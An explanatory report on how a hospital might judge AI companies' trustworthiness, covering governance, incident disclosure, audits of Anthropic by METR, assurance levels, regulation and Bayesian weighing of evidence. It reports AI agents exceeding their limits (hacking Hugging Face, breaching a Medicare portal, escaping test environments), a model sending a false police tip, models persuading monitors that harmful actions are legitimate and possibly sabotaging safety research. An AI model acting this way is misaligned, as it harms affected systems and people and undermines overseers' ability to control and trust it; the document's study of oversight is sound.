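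At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In September 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents involving its models. That pause is weaker evidence of the company's character than a delay nobody had demanded, because even a careless company has good reason to stop and make repairs after a public failure.

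### Trusts, foundations and founders

A company can also give power to people who don't profit from its sales. This could be a good signal, because a company that plans to put profit first has more to lose by giving them a real veto than one that doesn't. The strength of the signal depends on what those people can enforce.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune described the company's structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

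The trust can replace directors, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Since February, Anthropic's scaling policy has also required the trust to approve risk reports that justify going ahead largely on the grounds that the company adds little to the risk others already create. But electing directors is a slow way to stop a particular training run, and the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

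The founders' share would protect cautious and reckless decisions equally well from impatient investors. This protection also depends on particular people, because the founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The hospital would learn most from a case in which the trustees and management disagreed. Until such a case becomes public, the trust's promised independence is plausible but untested.

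OpenAI's structure gives an outside enforcer a larger role. In October 2025 the company signed an agreement with California's attorney general that left its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of OpenAI, grades the company's conduct since then. The agreement required the foundation to appoint, within a year, another director who did not also sit on the for-profit's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline.

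The state can easily check whether the foundation made an appointment on time, but it would have much more trouble proving that directors gave too little weight to the foundation's mission. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit business they are supposed to overrule.

OpenAI had to make the appointment, so doing so is no evidence of good faith. Its choice of someone known for work on AI safety is better evidence, because a less demanding candidate would also have satisfied the agreement. But OpenAI made that choice less than two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, when it badly needed to reassure people.

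### Incidents reported months late

Companies disclosed many incidents with AI agents in the autumn of 2026. Fortune counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

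Such delays have two parts. The time from an incident to its discovery depends on how well the company monitors its agents. The time from discovery to disclosure depends on the company's candour, its lawyers and how long it takes to work out what happened. Better monitoring won't help if a company notices an incident within two days and then says nothing for eight weeks. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the people affected.

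Late disclosure can still be evidence of honesty. The false tip had been marked as spam, so the public might never have learned of it if Anthropic had kept quiet. Disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty when the information is about to come out anyway or the company must report it by law. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI disclosed several other incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face. By then California's attorney general had announced an investigation.

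### What a count of incidents can show

A high count of reported incidents can reflect honesty as well as danger. The expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times p \times d \times q$$

where *N* is the number of tasks the company's agents carry out, *p* is the chance of an incident in each task, *d* is the share of incidents that the company detects, and *q* is the share of those that it discloses. Outsiders usually know only *R*.

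Incidents that victims, journalists and government testers discover for themselves can help outsiders estimate what share of its incidents a company reports. Outsiders can check how many of these incidents the company also reported. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

| | Company A | Company B |
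|---|---|---|
| Incidents the company reported | 12 | 3 |
| Incidents outsiders found | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents on both lists | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated share of incidents the company reports | 75% | 25% |
| Estimated total number of incidents | 16 | 12 |

Company A reported three of the four incidents that outsiders found, so it probably reports about three quarters of all its incidents. It reported 12, which suggests a total of about 16. Company B reported only 3 incidents but had about 12, so Company A reported four times as many but had only a third more. If Company A's agents also did twice as much work as Company B's, they had fewer incidents per task.

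With so few incidents, these estimates are very rough. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, but dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The company's list should include only incidents that it reported before outsiders did. Otherwise, a company could appear more honest by confirming what was already in the news.

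### Resignations and staff warnings

A count of staff protests is ambiguous in the same way. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports said. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

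Resigning is a sacrifice, so it is good evidence that the person means what they say. The number of resignations is much poorer evidence about the company, because it depends on whom the company hires and whether they feel free to speak. Suppose that in a given year, 20% of trustworthy companies and 10% of untrustworthy ones have an employee publicly resign over safety. The rate is higher at trustworthy companies because they hire people who care about safety and let them talk, while untrustworthy companies hire few such people and make those who leave sign non-disparagement agreements. A public resignation, taken alone, would then be evidence that the company is trustworthy.

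What the person says is more useful than the count. Robinson's job gave him direct knowledge of how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, so his account of them deserves more weight than his opinion of departments he didn't work in. Specific claims are also more useful than general ones, because an investigator can check whether a manager cut a particular test short but not whether a culture is broken.

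Signing a letter is usually a smaller sacrifice than resigning, especially when many colleagues sign too. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff at the four companies had asked the US government to help plan a slowdown in AI development. The request is evidence that concern is widespread among people who know the technology well, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between the four companies, because it was about the whole industry.

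### Keeping a record of commitments

A company's record of keeping its promises over several years is harder to fake than any single signal. To track this record, the evaluator should copy each commitment word for word, note its date and save the page, because companies edit their websites.

Before a commitment falls due, the evaluator should write down what would count as breaking it. For example, a supplier that promises to tell customers about defects within 72 hours of discovery has clearly broken its promise if it takes longer, whereas a promise to tell them "promptly" sets no definite limit. If the wording is too vague to test, the evaluator should record that instead of inventing a deadline.

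Evaluators need to count revisions separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes this easier by including a changelog. It shows that the policy went from version 1.0 to 2.2 in its first 20 months, and from 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months of 2026. Some revisions strengthen or just clarify a policy, so evaluators have to compare the texts and note whether each change made the commitment stronger or weaker.

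A company that quietly weakens a commitment deserves a worse mark than one that announces the change, because the quiet change is harder to notice. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of doing this when it removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement.

The table applies these rules to four real commitments.

| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Status in early December 2026 |
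|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Training or deploying a model beyond the threshold without them | Openly weakened in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: add a director who sits only on the foundation's board within a year | No such appointment by late October 2026 | Kept in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026: give outside evaluators roughly the access of employees | No evaluators, or evaluators with much less access | Begun, according to Anthropic |
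| Anthropic, November 2026: as a trial, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones | Using it sooner | Untested until there is a new frontier model |

Untested promises should not count as kept. The hospital's supplier might have made 20 commitments, kept six when they fell due, broken one, weakened three before they fell due, and never been tested on the other ten. It could truthfully advertise that it has broken only one promise in 20, but it kept 86% of those that fell due, or 60% if the three weakened ones count as failures. The evaluator should publish all four counts, because each percentage leaves something out. The 86% is also imprecise because it is based on only seven promises. If those were a random sample of the supplier's conduct, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to nearly 100%.

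The promises aren't a random sample, because some are much easier to keep than others. Six reports published on time are weak evidence that a company would delay a profitable product to fix a defect. To judge whether it would, the hospital should look at commitments that were hard to keep, or soon would have been. These include the pledges to pause, which all four companies weakened.

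## Verifying a company's claims through outside auditors

Suppose the hospital's supplier promises to delete recordings after 30 days. The hospital can't search the supplier's servers, so it may never learn whether the supplier kept the promise, but an auditor could search them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts use information the developer has not published to check its claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards.

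### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test a model that a company sells, but companies also use models they haven't released. Only Anthropic's own staff could use the most capable model in its August 2026 risk report. Outsiders also can't see how a company trains its models, how much computing power it devotes to safety, what its monitoring catches, or what its managers decided after a worrying test result.

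Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing everything could help malicious people and would reveal commercially sensitive information, such as details of training. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential and add that interpreting them takes expertise. But a company that decides alone what to publish can soften or leave out unwelcome findings without anyone noticing.

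A true statement can tell the public less than the company knows. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. Someone who read only this version could reasonably have guessed a factor of 1.3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

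### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor accepted on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
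| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor about an important finding | Not yet feasible |

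The supplier's promise to delete recordings shows why each step up is harder. An auditor with little access could read the deletion policy and interview the engineer in charge. With more access, the auditor could choose 50 old recordings and search the servers for them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that there were no other servers and that nobody had copied the recordings into a training dataset under another name. It is much easier to confirm that the records a company hands over are genuine than that they are complete.

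The problem is worse for claims about a whole company, which may have hundreds of millions of transcripts of its models at work. No team of auditors can read them all, and the company won't let auditors take them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could read some material on the company's premises and that AI could summarise what is too sensitive to share. The auditors would then need a reason to trust the summaries. The paper calls for research and pilot audits to make the top two levels practical.

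One audit can also combine strong and weak evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise at the company. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, so the evidence for the repairs is weaker than the evidence for the flaws.

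Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, because a model can do harm without being released. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about the triage model might lapse as soon as the supplier updated the model. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would benefit if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine their cost estimates, but it doesn't weaken the point that outsiders need to know how much an auditor checked.

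### What METR found in a single document

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what auditors can learn with different amounts of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only Anthropic's internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October. The internal report contains material that the public version leaves out. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight.

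Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

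How long a finding of low risk stays valid depends on why the risk is low. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, each more capable model needs a new assessment. A hospital that remembered only "METR agreed that the risk was low" wouldn't know that the finding may not apply to a more capable model.

The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes some of METR's criticisms. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether its models could evade internal monitoring. METR thought this was a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, partly because the benchmark missed cases in which a model persuades the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since done this in real incidents. METR recommended that testers attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

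The internal report also included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research in two particular ways was higher. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Readers learned that the withheld evidence was less reassuring than the public evidence on both points, although they couldn't examine it.

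Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues write that they made minor changes after the company's feedback but did not change their conclusions. This is good evidence about this review, but the veto is still a problem. If companies can suppress reviews, published reviews may be more favourable than suppressed ones, and outsiders can't count how many were suppressed.

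An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

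A miscounted answer can be caught without access to secret models, but only if someone compares the summary with the underlying answers. The correction shows that even a limited audit can be worthwhile, and why an auditor should give separate verdicts on whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true. A hospital deciding whether to use a model mainly needs the first verdict, while the second helps it judge how far to rely on the company's next report.

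### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to.

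They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Public reporting left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

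The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A sceptical reader could therefore accept that progress had sped up but doubt that it had doubled.

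METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

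| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's control over the text | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact any non-public information |
| How Anthropic used that control | No veto and no redactions | It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
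| What readers can check | METR's arguments, and the public version of the report they concern | The analysis of benchmark scores, but not the evidence that most influenced METR |

METR knew much more in November, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. This trade-off is likely to recur, because the evidence most useful for judging a company's progress is often what its competitors most want. This makes McCandlish's defence plausible, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could use the same defence.

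The trade-off is weaker for less commercially sensitive questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A company can also let more people see the evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators or their advisers could then check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

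Access also depended on Anthropic's continued cooperation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows this only because METR disclosed it. An auditor should always list the checks it planned but could not carry out, since readers may otherwise assume that it checked everything and found no problems.

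The work still led to a finding that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The access terms of October 2026

On 15 October, while METR was still at work on the November assessment, Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. 春夏冬 describes three tiers.

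| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs, as decided by Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader than tier 1 | Without approval. Anthropic can require the removal of certain kinds of information, and evaluators can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified |
| 3 | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Similar to tier 2 |

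Six METR employees are the only evaluators in the third tier. They have company hardware and offices, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The main exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic argues that architecture seldom matters for assessing risk and that evaluators, who also work with its competitors, could leak it by accident. The company can approve exceptions when architecture does matter.

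The clearest improvement in the new terms is that they remove the veto. The journalist Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. That is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic still makes the final decision about which information falls into a category it can remove. Evaluators can object publicly, but they can't show readers the disputed information.

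The exclusion of customer data is a serious gap for the hospital, because METR could spend a year inside the company and still be unable to check directly whether old recordings remained on its servers. There are good reasons to keep patients' recordings from more strangers, but an auditor could check deletion without listening to anything, for example by searching for the ID numbers of files that should have been deleted. The hospital would have to ask for such a check in its contract.

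Other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, which works on biological security, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's assessment, though Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review.

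### An incident found while preparing for an audit

An audit can reveal a problem before the auditors have read anything. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to find these transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access.

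Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had missed this incident, not concealed it, because it didn't know which of its tests were connected to the internet. It found out because an outside organization was going to review the transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

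Finding the four known incidents is a modest test of the search. If it caught only half of all serious incidents, the chance of catching all four would be one in 16, so it probably catches more than half. But Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, which makes them easier to find than a new kind of incident. The second stage also relied on Claude to judge Claude models' conduct, so the reviewer may share some of their blind spots. METR or another auditor could test the search more fairly by planting records of invented incidents among the real records, without telling the people who run the search.

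### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can choose the details. Several governments have started to require more. The trade news site The Paypers describes the requirements in California and New York, the law firm Morrison Foerster the audits in Illinois, and The Next Web the EU's powers.

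| Law | In force | Main requirements and powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
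| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's law, with annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| EU's AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 3% penalty would be €1.5 billion, while New York's maximum for a first violation would be negligible by comparison.

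Legally required disclosure is weak evidence of a company's character, but others can check what the company discloses. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims.

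The second half of that plan is less developed than the first. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials must still decide which incident reports to look at first and how detailed the published frameworks must be, since vague frameworks would leave little for anyone to verify.

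Reporting deadlines have a similar limit, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference in those seven months, but an annual audit that tested how well the company searches for incidents might have.

The Illinois law is the first in any US state to require independent audits. How much the auditors have to check will matter a great deal. An audit that only confirms that a company has a framework and follows its own procedures could satisfy lawyers but reveal very little about risk.

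The EU relies less on private auditors because the Commission can evaluate models itself. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers a company's internal testing, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could inspect the companies' products but not the tests in which these incidents happened.

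### The case for independent certification

Few customers can use an audit report of several hundred pages, and even fewer can commission one. METR's November assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work. If 500 hospitals each investigated the same supplier as thoroughly, they would spend more than 260 years of work answering the same question, and the supplier would have to give 500 outside teams access. Having one auditor investigate and issue a certificate that every customer can rely on takes far less work.

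A certificate can also help customers reward care they would otherwise never see. If the supplier deletes recordings and a competitor only claims to, a certifier with access to both can tell which is honest, and the hospital can then pay that one more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence. A hospital could require them in its own tenders.

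Certification has failed before. Websites with certain privacy seals were worse than those without them. A useful certificate would need to state which claims the auditor tested, at which assurance level, on which version of the product, and when the certificate expires. The certifier should also publish how many applicants failed. Without those details, the hospital would learn hardly anything about its recordings from an "AI safety" certificate.

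Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the most serious risks can be audited yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the available tests. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone tries to audit compliance, because the standards for such an audit don't exist yet.

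Her argument is persuasive about loss of control but doesn't apply to every claim. There is a definite answer to whether a supplier deletes files on time, or whether it told customers about a defect within 72 hours. Certifiers could start with claims like these. For now, they should refuse to certify that a frontier model is aligned, because a certificate would suggest that somebody knows how to test for alignment.

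### Whether audits only move the trust to the auditor

A hospital that relies on METR's judgement of Anthropic has to trust METR. If it asks a second organisation to check METR, it has to trust that organisation too, and so on. This is a practical problem because an auditor may have its own reasons to judge a company leniently.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

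Gyges wrote in September, before the new access terms. Six people with staff-like access, whose conclusions Anthropic can't veto, are a stronger check than what came before, but the other complaints still apply. Six people can't follow everything at a large AI company, and no law requires Anthropic to keep them.

The importance of independence can be worked out. Let *d* be the chance that an auditor finds a serious problem if there is one, and *r* the chance that the public then hears about it. If auditors never report problems that don't exist, a clean report multiplies the odds of a serious problem by

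$$1 - d \times r$$

The table applies this to three invented auditors, for a reader who thought a serious problem as likely as not.

| Auditor | Chance of finding the problem | Chance that the public then hears about it | Probability of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with little access | 30% | 100% | 41% |
| Independent, with deep access | 80% | 90% | 22% |
| Dependent on the company, with deep access | 80% | 30% | 43% |

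The dependent auditor knows far more than the first one, but its clean report is slightly less reassuring. More access therefore does little for the public if the auditor is afraid to use what it learns. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Payment is the most obvious source of dependence. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, which it needed mostly for data analysis. This is better than a fee, but a nonprofit that relies on donations may not be able to audit every frontier company every year. Anthropic directly funds the work of Accenture, a large consultancy that also evaluates its models, and 春夏冬 reports that each company expects to spend at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture could survive losing one client, but a partnership of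 that size gives it a good reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic says that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the payment. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. A company that secretly hires three such auditors and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report, if the auditors' mistakes are independent. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Listing every audit in a public register before the work starts would also help, because anyone could then see which audits had no published report.

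Staff also move between auditors and companies. During the November assessment, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such moves are common; one of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people move in either direction. This would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer but make it harder to recruit auditors, because most experts in the field have worked for, or might like to work for, the companies they would audit.

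To oversee the auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. Such a body would be useful even if nobody supervised it in turn, because a supervisor that inspects many auditors can compare their work and notice when one misses problems that the others keep finding.

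Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence as well as their verdict. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but they could judge its reasoning. She points to METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code. Publication also makes it harder for a company to benefit from a friendly evaluator, because other scientists can see when the work is poor.

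This is the best of the replies because it reduces how much anyone has to take on trust instead of adding another party to trust, but redactions also weaken it the most. In November, METR could show readers its analysis of the benchmarks but not most of the evidence that had influenced it most, so outsiders could only partly assess METR's work. A regulator with the power to see the unredacted version could check some of what outsiders could not.

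Using more than one auditor would also help, and Anthropic says it wants several in its third tier, each publishing its own analysis. Their agreement would be the strongest evidence if they had different funders and chose their own questions. A second clean report would add much less if Anthropic selected all the auditors, gave them the same documents and could end all their contracts.

The objection is correct that an audit never removes the need for trust. But the hospital doesn't need to trust METR in the way it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic, because METR doesn't earn money when the hospital buys the model. A concealed failure that later became public could also damage METR's reputation for finding such failures, which is the main thing it has to offer. This gives METR a reason to look for failures, but the reason is weaker when a company can redact the evidence of what the auditor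 missed.

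## Combining the evidence into a judgement for a particular use

A hospital choosing an AI supplier may have the supplier's safety report, an auditor's verdict, two published rankings and results from the hospital's own tests. These differ greatly in quality, and a plain average would give the supplier's self-assessment as much weight as the audit. A better method is to consider one claim at a time and judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports it.

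### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. As with trust signals, multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the supplier claims there is little risk that it will leak or misuse customers' data, and the hospital initially thinks this is as likely to be true as false. The supplier publishes a reassuring report on its own security, an independent auditor passes it, and an index that draws on the same documents gives the supplier a good grade. The percentages below are invented.

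| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance of seeing it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| The supplier's own report | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| A pass from the auditor | 90% | 30% | 3 | 78% |
| A good grade in the index | 98% | 97% | 1.01 | 78% |

The odds start at 1. The report raises them to 1.19, a probability of 1.19/2.19, or 54%. The audit triples them to 3.56, a probability of 78%.

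The supplier's report adds little because most companies with a problem would publish one too. Publishing no report would have been more informative. The likelihood ratio would have been 5%/20%, lowering the hospital's confidence from 50% to 20%. A failed audit would have lowered that confidence from 54% to about 15%.

The index adds almost nothing because its good grade was nearly certain once the documents were public. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a formula that shows how much a second piece of evidence, *E*₂, adds to a first, *E*₁, in support of a claim *C*:

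$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

The right-hand side is large only if the second piece of evidence would be unlikely given the first, but much more likely if the claim were also true. For the index it is 98%/97.8%, or 1.002. If the hospital mistakenly gave the index the same weight as a second independent audit, its confidence in the claim would jump to 91%.

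### Nobody knows how often audits are wrong

The 78% depends mostly on the audit's assumed error rates, which nobody has measured for audits of AI companies.

| Auditor passes the supplier if the claim is true | Auditor passes the supplier if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 99% | 30% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 64% |

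An auditor who almost never fails an honest company raises the final probability by only two percentage points. Catching more of the dishonest companies raises it much more. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original audit, someone who began at 20% would end at 47%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 93%.

Researchers can measure an evaluator's error rate when experts have already judged the cases. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes one such measurement from IatroBench, a benchmark in which six frontier models each answered 60 medical scenarios ten times. Some answers were harmful because they withheld help the patient needed. An AI judge found no such harm in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated as harmful.

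A pass from an evaluator that passes 73% of bad cases has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.73, or 1.37, even if the evaluator never fails a good case. Passing an audit that weak would raise the hospital's confidence from 54% to only 62%. The 73% figure comes from judgements of single answers for one kind of harm, so it can't be used as an estimate for company audits, but it is a reason not to assume that evaluators are usually right.

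Without measurements, people have to estimate. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing different roles. Simulating the experts makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. It is more honest to try several plausible error rates, as in the table, and see whether the decision changes.

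### How much confidence is enough

Whether 78% is enough depends on what the hospital stands to gain and lose. If relying on the claim gains *G* when it is true and loses *L* when it is false, relying on it is worthwhile on average only if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true. If a failure costs nine times what a success gains, *p* must be above 90%. At 78%, the hospital would gain 0.78 and lose 0.22 × 9, or 1.98, for an expected loss of 1.2.

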